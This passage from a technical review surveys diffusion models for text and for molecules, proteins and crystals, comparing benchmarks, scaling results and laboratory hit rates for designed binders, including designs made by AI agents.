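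Early diffusion models for text performed worse than autoregressive ones. On a standard collection of news sentences, D3PM with masking had a perplexity of 76.9, compared with 43.6 for an autoregressive transformer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In 2023 Ishaan Gulrajani and Tatsunori Hashimoto estimated that their text diffusion model, which worked on continuous vectors, needed 64 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. In 2024 Shen Nie and colleagues estimated that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much.

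### Diffusion language models in use

Interest grew after Aaron Lou, Chenlin Meng and Ermon showed in 2024 that the ratio method could compete with GPT-2 at a similar size. Ermon then co-founded a company, Inception, to test it at scales a university couldn't afford. In an interview on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, summarised by aadimnepal (2026), he compares an autoregressive model to a typewriter, which can't go back, and a diffusion model to an editor revising a whole draft. The comparison overstates what the simplest masked models can do, because they never change a token after filling it in. Newer ones can mask or replace tokens they have already filled in.

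LLaDA, published in February 2025 by Nie and colleagues at Renmin University and Ant Group, was the first widely studied diffusion language model comparable in size to popular open models. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 65.9%, against 65.4% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. LLaDA scored much higher on school mathematics and lower on several tests of common sense. The two models differed in training data as well as method, so these comparisons don't show that diffusion models learn more from each token.

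Diffusion language models don't have to generate text in a fixed direction, so in principle they should work backward about as well as forward. One experiment tested this with lines from Chinese poems. GPT-4o correctly supplied the next line 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time. LLaDA, a diffusion model, was much worse at supplying the next line, with about half correct, but it got the previous line right more than 40% of the time.

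The commercial case for diffusion language models rests on speed. An autoregressive model has to move its weights from memory to the processor for each new token, and when it serves one user, it spends most of its time moving them. A diffusion model works on many tokens at once, so it does more arithmetic each time it moves the weights. The smaller version of Inception's Mercury Coder, released in 2025, generated 1,109 tokens per second on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 59 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Both solved 88% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programs. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users together, because an autoregressive model can then use each weight for many tokens too.

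In May 2025, Google showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that produced 1,479 tokens per second after a start-up delay of 0.84 seconds. Google compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its small autoregressive model.

| Test | Gemini Diffusion | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (newer programming problems) | 30.9% | 28.5% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 20.0% |
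| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 56.5% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 15.0% | 21.0% |
| Global MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages) | 69.1% | 79.0% |

The two models were about equal on code and mathematics, where the AIME difference was one question out of 30. Gemini Diffusion was clearly worse at science, general reasoning and languages. Code may suit it because programs contain a lot of predictable structure that can be filled in at once, but Google's comparison doesn't test that explanation.

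Later models were larger and faster. In late 2025 Ant Group released LLaDA2.0, a model with 100 billion parameters that it made by retraining an autoregressive model. On average it roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, an autoregressive model with less than a third as many parameters. LLaDA2.1, released in February 2026, can correct tokens it has already written and reached 892 tokens per second on a coding test. Inception released Mercury 2 the same month. It generates about 1,000 tokens per second and can reason before answering.

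Ermon conceded in March 2026 that Mercury 2 was below frontier quality. He recommended it for voice assistants, code suggestions and other uses where speed matters. He attributed the remaining gap to investment. Autoregressive models had received enormous resources, and chips and serving software were designed around generating one token at a time. He has a commercial interest in that explanation, but the success of LLaDA and Mercury makes it plausible that diffusion faces no hard limit on text quality. Investment is a weaker explanation for the extra compute that masked diffusion needed in controlled comparisons, because those gave both methods similar networks and data.

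### When training data run short

Those comparisons assumed a constant supply of new text. Two research groups found in 2025 that the ranking can reverse when a model has to train on the same text many times. An autoregressive model has the same prediction task on every pass, whereas a masked diffusion model has a new one, because a sentence of 20 tokens can be masked in about a million ways.

Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon trained about 200 models of both kinds on small collections of web text. With 100 million distinct tokens, the autoregressive models did better at first but then began to memorise the data, and their best loss on new text was 3.71. The diffusion models kept improving over hundreds of passes through the data and reached 3.55. Repeated data were nearly as useful as new data for about four passes in autoregressive training and about 100 in diffusion training.

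The compute at which diffusion caught up grew as $U^{2.17}$, where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, so ten times more distinct text raises it by a factor of about 150. Diffusion gains most where data are scarce and compute is plentiful. A developer with trillions of tokens may not have enough compute for diffusion to catch up.

Jinjie Ni and colleagues at the National University of Singapore found the same reversal as Prabhudesai's study in larger runs, though they criticised the loss that study used. They trained a billion-parameter diffusion model for 480 passes over a billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. They also found that task performance could keep improving after the loss on new text had started to rise, so loss alone can make a model look overtrained too early.

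Researchers dispute whether diffusion itself explains the advantage. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), Zitian Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and concluded that randomly masking the input accounted for most of the gain. They obtained similar gains from two ordinary ways of preventing memorisation: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its parameters small. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford separately found that autoregressive models trained on repeated data do best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. If the autoregressive models in the original comparisons had too little protection against memorisation, those comparisons overstated diffusion's advantage.

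Prabhudesai's group had tried some of these remedies, with contrary results. Hiding random input tokens and adding dropout to the attention layers did not bring their autoregressive models level with masked diffusion. Training those models to predict the tokens in several orders did help, and more orders helped more. Masked diffusion in effect trains on all orders at once, so this supports the view that its advantage comes from the variety of prediction tasks. An autoregressive model could be given much of that variety without diffusion, but it would need extra compute to learn it.

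## 2016 to 2024: generative models for molecules and the adoption of diffusion

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, draw it as a network of atoms and bonds, or list the position of each atom in space. The text form suits language models, while a list of positions is more like an image. From 2016, researchers tried the main families of generative model on molecules, usually a few years after others had tried them on images. By 2022 diffusion models were outperforming the other families on a standard collection of small molecules, and researchers soon applied them to drug docking, proteins and crystals.

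### Molecules as text

The usual text format for molecules, SMILES, has letters for atoms and symbols for some of the bonds. Carbon dioxide is O=C=O. Benzene is c1ccccc1, where the small letters stand for carbon atoms in an aromatic ring and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close it.

In *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016) trained variational autoencoders on molecules written as text strings, using a design closely based on one for English sentences. The encoder turns each string into a list of 156 or 196 numbers, depending on the dataset, and another network predicts chemical properties from them. A program can then change the numbers in the direction that improves a predicted property and decode the result into a new molecule. The aim was to make it easier to search for drugs, since chemists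 have made only about $10^8$ substances and estimates of possible drug-like molecules range from $10^{23}$ to $10^{60}$.

The decoder often produced strings that did not represent any molecule, because one missing bracket or ring number makes a string invalid. The share of valid strings ranged from 70% to less than 1%.

Three months later, *Generating Focussed Molecule Libraries for Drug Discovery with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Segler, Kogej and colleagues, 2017) largely solved that problem with plain next-token prediction. Its recurrent network had 21 million parameters and was trained on 1.4 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of biologically tested compounds. The training text contained 72 million characters but only 51 distinct ones. The network had to remember open rings over long stretches of text, for example over 32 characters in morphine. Even so, 97.7% of the nearly one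 million strings it generated were valid, and about 848,000 of them were distinct molecules absent from the training data.

Segler and colleagues also borrowed the practice of training on a large general collection and then retraining on a small specialized one. After retraining on molecules active against malaria, the network reproduced 28% of 1,240 active, chemist-designed molecules that the researchers had held back. For the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, it reproduced 14% of 6,051 such molecules.

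### GANs and atom-by-atom placement

A SMILES string imposes an order on the atoms, which a molecule does not have. There are 362,880 ways to number nine atoms, and a model that computes probabilities must either pick one numbering or account for all of them. A GAN avoids the problem because it never computes a probability. De Cao and Kipf (2018), in *MolGAN*, built a generator that outputs the whole molecule at once, as one table of atom types and another of bonds. (A GAN called ORGAN had already generated SMILES strings in 2017.)

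De Cao and Kipf tested MolGAN on QM9, a collection of 133,885 organic molecules with up to nine atoms heavier than hydrogen. MolGAN's molecules were valid 98.1% of the time, but only 10.4% of the valid ones were distinct, so 10,000 samples contained about 1,000 different valid molecules. The same number of samples from GraphVAE, an autoencoder, would contain about 4,200, even though only 55.7% of its output was valid. When De Cao and Kipf rewarded MolGAN's generator for useful chemical properties, the distinct share fell to about 2%, the level at which they stopped training. GANs for images also tended to produce repetitive output, but repetition is a worse fault in a tool for finding new compounds.

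Strings and bond tables don't include the atoms' positions in space, which many molecular properties depend on. Gebauer, Gastegger and Schütt (2019), in *Symmetry-adapted generation of 3d point sets for the targeted discovery of molecules*, placed atoms in space one at a time, a procedure they compared to PixelCNN. Their model, G-SchNet, picks an existing atom at random as a focus and chooses the type of a new atom to place near it. It then predicts the new atom's distance from each existing atom and draws a position that fits those distances. Rotating the unfinished molecule doesn't change any of the distances, so the predicted position rotates with it.

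About 77% of G-SchNet's molecules were valid. In generated molecules that matched the QM9 test set, the atoms were typically about 0.21 ångströms from the nearest stable arrangement. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon-carbon bond is about 1.5 ångströms long. But the model still had to place atoms in an artificial order, and it could not move an atom after placing it.

### Adapting diffusion to atoms

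Diffusion can move all the atoms together at every step, so they don't need an order. However, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) report in *GeoDiff* that applying the method used for images directly to the shapes of molecules gave poor results.

One difficulty is orientation. A photograph has a top and a bottom, but a molecule is the same molecule however one turns it, even though its coordinates change. A generator should therefore give every orientation the same probability. Xu and colleagues proved that this holds if the starting noise has no preferred direction and every denoising step is equivariant, meaning that

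$$f(Rx)=R\,f(x)$$

for any rotation $R$. Gaussian noise around a fixed centre already meets the first condition. The second depends on the network.

In March 2022 Hoogeboom, Satorras and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Diffusion for Molecule Generation in 3D*, presented a diffusion model, EDM, that generates both the atoms and their positions. Each layer of its network moves atom $i$ by

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{x_i-x_j}{d_{ij}+1}\,\phi(h_i,h_j,d_{ij}),$$

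where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two atoms, $h_i$ describes atom $i$, and $\phi$ is a small network that outputs a single number. That number decides whether atom $j$ pulls atom $i$ closer or pushes it away, and how strongly. Rotating the molecule leaves all distances unchanged, so $\phi$ gives the same numbers, while the arrows $x_i-x_j$ turn with the molecule. The total movement therefore turns too.

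Location needs a different fix because a generator can't treat all locations in infinite space as equally likely; the probabilities could not add up to one. EDM keeps the average position of the atoms at zero and removes any overall shift from the noise. For example, if three atoms on a line receive noise of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, EDM subtracts the average of 0.2 and uses 0.3, −0.3 and 0.0.

Atom types are categories, with nothing halfway between carbon and nitrogen. EDM represents each type as a list of 0s with a single 1, so carbon is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) if the options are hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. It adds Gaussian noise to the list, and at the end of generation it almost always picks the type whose value is closest to 1. This is simpler than the discrete noise that worked best for text.

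Hoogeboom and colleagues also multiplied the lists encoding atom types by 0.25, so that noise hides the types sooner than the positions. During generation, the model therefore forms the rough layout first and assigns atom types later. This improved results significantly.

Molecules vary in size, while images from one generator all have the same number of pixels. EDM therefore samples the number of atoms from the distribution of molecule sizes in the training data before it starts denoising.

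The rest, including the unweighted loss, is close to the 2020 image model of Ho and colleagues. That loss improved both sample quality and likelihood for molecules, whereas for images it had improved quality but slightly worsened likelihood.

### Results on small molecules

To check EDM's output, Hoogeboom and colleagues inferred bonds from the distances between atoms. They counted an atom as stable if it had the right number of bonds, and a molecule as stable if all its atoms were stable. The table gives results on QM9.

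| Model | Method | Stable atoms | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-NF | Equivariant normalising flow | 85.0% | 4.9% |
| G-SchNet | One atom at a time | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GDM | Diffusion, not equivariant | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| GDM-aug | The same, trained on rotated copies | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| EDM | Equivariant diffusion | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| Real QM9 molecules | | 99.0% | 95.2% |

A normalising flow generates data by passing noise through a reversible transformation. Small differences in the percentage of stable atoms matter because one unstable atom makes the whole molecule unstable. If errors were independent, an 18-atom molecule would be stable 79% of the time when 98.7% of atoms are stable, and 5% of the time when 85.0% are.

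The two GDM rows help separate the effect of diffusion from that of equivariance. GDM, which uses diffusion without equivariance, did slightly worse than G-SchNet when trained without rotated copies and slightly better with them. Building the symmetry into the network added another 10 percentage points. The comparison with G-SchNet is less well controlled because Gebauer and colleagues had trained on 50,000 molecules and EDM used 100,000.

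EDM also avoided MolGAN's repetition. By a separate test of validity, 91.9% of its molecules were valid, and nearly all of those were distinct.

QM9 molecules are much smaller than most drugs. On GEOM, a collection of 430,000 molecules with 44 atoms on average, 81.3% of EDM's atoms were stable. The bond rule is unreliable for molecules this large and accepts only 86.5% of the atoms in the real data, so Hoogeboom and colleagues did not report how many whole molecules were stable. Later work refined the approach. For example, *Equivariant Neural Diffusion for Molecule Generation* (Cornet, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that learns how to add noise instead of using a process fixed in advance.

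The next table compares the first use of each method on images with its first use on molecules, among the models described here.

| Method | Images | Molecules | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 2013 | 2016 | 3 years |
| GAN | 2014 | 2017 (text), 2018 (graphs) | 3 to 4 years |
| Autoregressive | 2016 | 2017 (text), 2019 (atoms in space) | 1 to 3 years |
| Diffusion | 2015 | 2021 (shapes), 2022 (whole molecules) | 6 to 7 years |

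Diffusion's lag looks longest only because the method went unnoticed for its first five years. EDM appeared 21 months after Ho and colleagues' model made diffusion competitive on images. The paper that introduced EDM also showed that it outperformed competing models on QM9, so three of the four maturity dates for small molecules coincide.

### Predicting the shape of a known molecule

ConfGF, the 2021 entry in the table, applied score matching to an easier problem. Chemists often know a molecule's atoms and bonds, but not the shapes it takes as it twists and bends. ConfGF estimated scores for the distances between atoms and converted them into movements of the atoms. Adding random noise to the distances can produce sets that no real object could have, such as a triangle with two short sides and one very long one, so the network trained on impossible inputs.

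GeoDiff, from the same month as EDM, adds noise to the atoms' positions instead. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, who had developed score-based models for images, were among its authors. It was tested on drug-like molecules from GEOM. In the table, coverage is the share of reference shapes that some generated shape matches to within 1.25 ångströms, and precision is the share of generated shapes that match a reference.

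| Method | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ConfGF | 62.2% | 23.4% |
| GeoDiff | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| RDKit | 60.9% | 72.2% |
| GeoDiff with a force field | 92.3% | 84.5% |

RDKit, a free chemistry program that doesn't rely on deep learning, was more precise than the diffusion model GeoDiff on its own but found fewer of the possible molecular shapes. RDKit finishes by adjusting each shape with a force field, a set of formulas for the energy of stretched bonds and crowded atoms. When Xu and colleagues added the same kind of step to GeoDiff, it outperformed RDKit on both measures.

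### DiffDock and the problem of impossible poses

A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, and docking means predicting where and how it attaches, known as its pose. Older programs such as AutoDock Vina try many poses and score each with a formula based on physics. Early neural networks used regression to predict a single pose quickly. But if a molecule might fit equally well on the left or the right of a protein, the prediction with the smallest expected error is in the middle, where the molecule may not fit at all.

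*DiffDock* (Corso, Stärk and colleagues, 2022) used diffusion to sample from the possible poses instead of averaging them. Bond lengths and angles hardly change during docking, so DiffDock adds noise only to the molecule's position, its orientation and the twist around each rotatable bond, rather than to every atom's coordinates. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 7 rotatable bonds, that means 13 numbers instead of 90. The program generates several poses, and a second network picks the one most likely to be right.

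On PDBBind, a collection of measured protein–molecule pairs, DiffDock's top-ranked prediction was within 2 ångströms of the true pose 38% of the time. The best search-based program reached 23% and the best earlier neural network 20%. With computer-predicted protein structures, DiffDock's success rate fell to 21.7%, still about twice that of any other method.

*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) cast doubt on diffusion's apparent lead over its rivals by checking whether the predicted poses were physically possible. Its tests check for wrong bond lengths, bent aromatic rings, very high energies and atoms that overlap with the protein. The paper compared five neural networks with two conventional programs, Vina and Gold. The table gives the share of predictions within 2 ångströms of the true pose.

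| Program | Familiar complexes | Familiar, physically valid | New complexes, physically valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% | 12% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% | 55% |
| Vina | 58% | 56% | 58% |

The familiar complexes come from the Astex Diverse set, an established test, and more than half of them were in the data that researchers had used as the source of the networks' training examples. The new complexes date from 2021 or later. On proteins unlike any in the training data, the five networks produced almost no poses that were both accurate and valid. Tests on PDBBind had not exposed this weakness because the test complexes, though newer than the training ones, could involve similar proteins.

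The comparison put DiffDock at somewhat of a disadvantage because it had to search the whole protein, while Gold and Vina searched a region of about 25 ångströms around the right site, but that can't explain the impossible poses. Adjusting the poses with a force field repaired many of them, as it had for GeoDiff, but DiffDock still performed worse than both conventional programs.

Corso, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Confident Steps to New Pockets*, built a harder benchmark from different kinds of binding sites and confirmed that existing networks generalised very poorly. More data, larger models and synthetic examples helped significantly. So did training the network that generates poses with feedback from the network that rates them, a method that requires no measured poses for the new proteins.

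### Protein backbones and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. By 2021 two neural networks, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, could predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Designing a new protein is the reverse problem of finding a sequence that folds into a chosen shape.

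Baker's group turned its structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, into a generator called RFdiffusion (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023, *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*). RFdiffusion starts with amino acids at random positions and uses RoseTTAFold to denoise them step by step into a realistic backbone, the chain without its side groups. Another program then chooses which amino acid goes at each position in the chain. Imagen had similarly reused a language model, but the network RFdiffusion reuses comes from its own field and does the denoising itself.

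Users can hold part of a structure fixed while the model generates the rest. If the fixed part is another protein, the result can be a binder, a protein that attaches to it. Users can also make a variation on a known design by adding only some noise to an existing protein and then removing that noise, as *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains. Researchers have made binders this way against targets including snake venoms. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later version that generates all the atoms, not just the backbone.

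AlphaFold 3 brought diffusion to structure prediction in May 2024. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the system from proteins to complexes that include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a simpler module called the Pairformer replaces the main processing block of AlphaFold 2. In the last stage, a diffusion model replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and moves them into place, guided by the Pairformer's output.

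AlphaFold 3's diffusion model has no built-in equivariance. It is trained on structures in random orientations instead, the same approach that had left GDM 10 percentage points behind EDM. The results may differ because the GDM experiment used small networks and 100,000 molecules, while a much larger model with more varied data can learn the symmetry from examples. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has published an equivariant AlphaFold 3 for comparison. Without equivariance, designers can use an ordinary transformer and apply one method to every kind of molecule.

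AlphaFold 3 also strengthened the case for neural networks in docking. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that it places small molecules within 2 ångströms of their experimentally determined positions significantly more often than traditional docking tools do. This kind of measure, which had overstated DiffDock's performance, does not show whether the predicted poses are physically valid.

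### Crystals

A crystal repeats the same small block of atoms in every direction. A model has to generate the atoms in one block, their positions, and the block's size and shape (the lattice). An atom that moves out through one face comes back in through the opposite one, so the noise added to its position has to wrap around.

*MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner, 2023) presented a diffusion model from Microsoft that refines a crystal's atom types, positions and lattice together. Its crystals were more than twice as likely as those of earlier generators to be both new and stable, and more than 15 times closer to the nearest local energy minimum. These results come from calculations rather than measurements. Fine-tuning the model on labelled examples lets users specify chemistry, symmetry, hardness or magnetism.

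MatterGen uses separate noise processes for atom types, positions and the lattice. *DiffCrysGen* (2025) handles all three in a single process and reports sampling 100 to 1,000 times faster than existing methods, with no loss of diversity. In image diffusion, faster sampling also followed soon after competitive quality.

*DiffSyn* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare comparison of several generative methods on the same materials data. It collected 23,961 published recipes for zeolites, porous crystals that industry uses as catalysts. One zeolite can have many recipes, with different temperatures, times and ingredients. A GAN collapsed to a single recipe, while an autoencoder and a normalising flow covered the range but also produced many bad recipes. The diffusion model's recipes were over 25% closer to the published ones than those of the next best method. The diffusion model used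 a U-Net and classifier-free guidance, both borrowed from image generation.

### How much data there is

Some molecular collections rival those for images in number, but not the ones that contain measured structures.

| Collection | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Small molecules, calculated positions | 133,885 |
| GEOM | Molecules with several calculated shapes each | 430,000 |
| ChEMBL, as used in 2017 | Biologically tested molecules, as text | 1.4 million |
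| PDBBind, as used by DiffDock | Proteins with a small molecule attached | 17,347 |
| Protein Data Bank | Measured structures, mostly of proteins | More than 200,000 |
| AlphaFold Database | Predicted protein structures | Over 214 million |

The last figure comes from *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. By comparison, the first DALL·E trained on 250 million captioned images. Researchers can compute more data on small molecules, but each new entry in the Protein Data Bank takes laboratory work. The AlphaFold Database is a thousand times larger than the Protein Data Bank, but its structures are predictions from a model trained on the smaller collection, so they add less than the same number of measured structures would.

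Protein sequences are much easier to collect than structures, since a laboratory can read them from DNA. They are also strings, which made them an obvious target for language models.

### Protein language models and the limits of size

The best-known protein language models are the ESM series, which began at Meta in 2019. They are transformers that treat each amino acid as a token and learn to fill in amino acids hidden from a sequence, as BERT had done with words a year earlier. The method came directly from language models, and little changed apart from the vocabulary. ESM-2 has up to 15 billion parameters, and the largest later model has 98 billion. ESMFold, which supplied the predicted structures in DiffDock's tests, builds on ESM-2.

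A common use is to judge mutations without any further training. The score for replacing an amino acid is

$$\log p(\text{mutant}\mid\text{rest of the sequence})-\log p(\text{original}\mid\text{rest of the sequence}).$$

A score far below zero suggests that evolution has avoided the change, and so that it probably damages the protein.

Researchers disagree about whether larger protein language models are better. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that they are, noting that each larger ESM model improved on the last, that the loss closely follows a power law, and that the models still seem undertrained after an amount of training that would be enough for text models. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found diminishing returns and a plateau in the training loss. After one pass through a reduced dataset, their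 35-million-parameter model predicted sequences about as well as the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2.

Medium-sized models mostly perform best on practical tasks. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, found that models predict the effects of mutations less well beyond a certain size. They attribute this to the probability a model assigns to the whole protein. Predictions are best when that probability is moderate, because they then reflect the variation among related proteins.

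A model can predict a protein's sequence much better than another model and still be worse at telling harmful mutations from harmless ones. In an invented example, one model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40%, a harmless substitute 30% and a harmful one 1%. The two mutations score −0.3 and −3.7, which separates them clearly. A second model that has nearly memorised the protein might give the original 99.8% and each substitute 0.1%. Both mutations then score −6.9, so the scores cannot be used to choose between them. Likelihood had been a similarly poor guide to the quality of generated images.

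Other tests gave broadly similar results. According to *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, larger models were no better at predicting how strongly antibodies bind or whether they clump together, and only marginally better at predicting their stability when heated. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* adds that ESM-2's developers did not increase the training data along with the model's size, which may have held back the largest versions. Larger text models may not be reliably better either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis by Lourie and colleagues in which only 39% of 46 tasks improved predictably with scale.

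A 2026 experiment suggests that data limits the gains from larger models. Researchers trained four sizes of *ProteomeLM*, which models all the proteins of an organism together, on 160 million proteins. The loss fell steadily as the model grew from 5.6 million to 36 million and then 112 million parameters, but the version with 328 million did no better and sometimes worse. Changing the number and width of its layers made little difference early in training. All four models had gone through the same proteins 210 times, and the researchers concluded that the largest was overfitting.

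## 2023 to 2026: how designed molecules perform in the laboratory and the clinic

Most scores for generated molecules come from other computer programs. People can see at a glance that a generated hand has six fingers, but to find out whether a generated protein will attach to a virus, someone has to make it and test it. RFdiffusion can generate the backbone of a protein with 100 amino acids in 11 seconds on one graphics card, while even a fast laboratory needs about two weeks to find out whether a design binds. For a drug, the decisive tests are in patients and take years.

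### What counts as a hit

Laboratory tests of designed proteins mostly measure binding. Researchers fix one protein to a sensor, wash the other over it, and watch the signal rise as the two attach. They express the strength of binding as a dissociation constant, $K_D$, the concentration at which the binder fills half of the available sites. At a concentration $c$, it fills

$$\frac{c}{c+K_D}$$

of them, so a lower $K_D$ means tighter binding.

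The concentration used in a test therefore affects the hit rate. At 10 micromolar (µM), a design with a $K_D$ of 10 µM fills half the sites, and one with a $K_D$ of 30 nanomolar (nM), or 0.03 µM, fills 99.7%. At 10 nM, the first fills 0.1% and the second 25%. Both can count as hits in a test at 10 µM, although the weaker one would be useless as a drug at low doses.

Binding can also look tighter than it is if the target's molecules are joined in pairs, because one half of a pair can stay bound while the other detaches. A hit doesn't show that the design binds at the intended site, or that it binds only the target.

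### RFdiffusion's binders

Watson and colleagues tested their own RFdiffusion designs against five proteins, including the insulin receptor and a protein from the influenza virus. They made 95 designs for each target and counted a design as a hit if, at 10 µM, it gave at least half the signal of a known binder. The hit rate was 19%, with hits on all five targets. Their previous method, Rosetta, which relies on physical energy calculations, had required thousands of designs per target.

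On four of the targets, the success rate was roughly 100 times higher than for older designs. Watson and colleagues attribute about a tenfold gain to RFdiffusion and another tenfold gain to AlphaFold 2, which they used to discard unpromising designs before making any. For PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs, they estimate that the older designs would have had a 3.7% success rate with the same filter.

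The best binders to two of the targets had a $K_D$ of about 30 nM without further improvement. Electron microscopy of one influenza binder attached to its target showed a structure that matched the design to within 0.63 ångströms, which is much stronger evidence of an accurate design than a binding signal.

Success rates depended heavily on the task. Of 96 proteins designed around a fragment of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, 55 bound p53's natural partner. Of 608 designs meant to assemble into symmetrical groups, at least 87 formed groups of about the right size. Only one of 48 designs for 20-sided particles produced particles that looked uniform under the microscope.

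BindCraft soon emerged as a strong alternative to diffusion. It uses AlphaFold 2 to design binders by adjusting a sequence until the predicted structure fits the target. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

### From small binders to antibodies

Antibodies are a more valuable class of drug but harder to design, because they bind their targets with flexible loops. Models also have fewer examples to learn from, since about 8,100 of the more than 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank are of antibodies. Bennett, Watson and colleagues (2025) retrained RFdiffusion on the antibody structures in *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*. They tested 95 designs for some targets and screened 9,000 for others by yeast display, in which yeast cells carry the designs on their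 surfaces and researchers collect the cells that stick to the target.

Bennett and colleagues described their success rates as "quite low". The best initial designs had a $K_D$ of 78 nM for the influenza protein and 5.5 µM for the coronavirus spike protein. Rounds of mutation and selection in yeast then tightened binding about a hundredfold. One coronavirus design attached to the right site in the wrong orientation, and they counted it as a failure, though it would have passed an ordinary binding test.

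Another design recognised a fragment found on neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, but did not bind a version with one altered amino acid. However, immune cells fitted with binders of this kind did not detectably kill the cancer. The binding may have been too weak, or the tumour cells may have carried too little of the fragment.

Later designs had much higher hit rates. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) introduced Chai-2, and Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025) described a competing system. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested small proteins that AI agents had designed with publicly available programs.

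| System | Designs tested | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | Who tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, small proteins | 95 on each of 5 targets | Half the signal of a known binder, at 10 µM | 19% | Developers |
| Chai-2, antibodies | Up to 20 per format on 52 targets | Signal over three times background | 15.5% | Reported by the developer |
| JAM-2, single-domain antibodies | 45 on each of 16 targets | Binding in a yes-or-no screen | 39% | Developer |
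| JAM-2, full-length antibodies | 45 on each of 16 targets | The same | 18% | Developer |
| Claude agents, small proteins | 1,320 on 15 targets | Combined verdict of two laboratories | 27% | Two contract laboratories |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the targets and tests differ. Chai-2 found at least one binder for 26 of its 52 targets, none of which had a known antibody structure. Chai Discovery wrote that earlier methods' hit rates rarely exceeded 0.1%. Its first report did not confirm where the designs attached, but a follow-up, *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*, found that measured structures closely matched the predictions.

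Nabla Bio chose its 16 targets from Chai's list. For one of them, TNFL9, Chai had reported that all of its single-domain designs bound, but none of Nabla's did. Nabla pointed out that Chai had used a version of TNFL9 joined in pairs, which could have inflated Chai's hit rate. Nabla is a competitor, but its objection is reasonable, and a laboratory could check it by repeating the test with unpaired TNFL9. Neither company has published enough about its model to show how much of its success came from diffusion.

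BoltzGen, from MIT, is better evidence for diffusion because its code is public and, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen*, several outside academic and industrial laboratories tested its designs. For six of nine proteins unlike any with a known binder, testing 15 or fewer designs of each type was enough to find nanomolar binders.

A designed molecule can bind its intended target and also bind others. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports a test in which researchers checked designs for 127 targets against all 127. They found intended binding for 115 targets and unintended binding for every one.

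Results still vary unpredictably between targets, most clearly in the experiment with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Agents chose where on each target to bind, ran the design programs and ranked 30 designs per target in each campaign. The contract laboratories then made and tested the designs without knowing their rank. Of the 90 designs for each target, 72 bound to TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, and none bound to a bacterial protein that binds maltose. The computed confidence scores differed little between failed and successful targets, with medians of 0.68 to 0.70 for the three worst targets and 0.72 for two of the successful ones.

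The scores were more useful within a target, where the designs ranked first bound 49% of the time. The measurements also had some uncertainty, since the two laboratories' results agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured.

### Why small molecules are a separate case

A laboratory can make almost any small protein the same way, by ordering its DNA and using cells or cell extracts to produce the protein. Each small-molecule drug needs its own sequence of chemical reactions, some of which chemists may have to invent. Researchers therefore make far fewer small molecules than proteins, and the public evidence comes mainly from individual drug projects rather than hit rates over many targets. Insilico Medicine (2026), one of the most advanced companies in the field, makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project.

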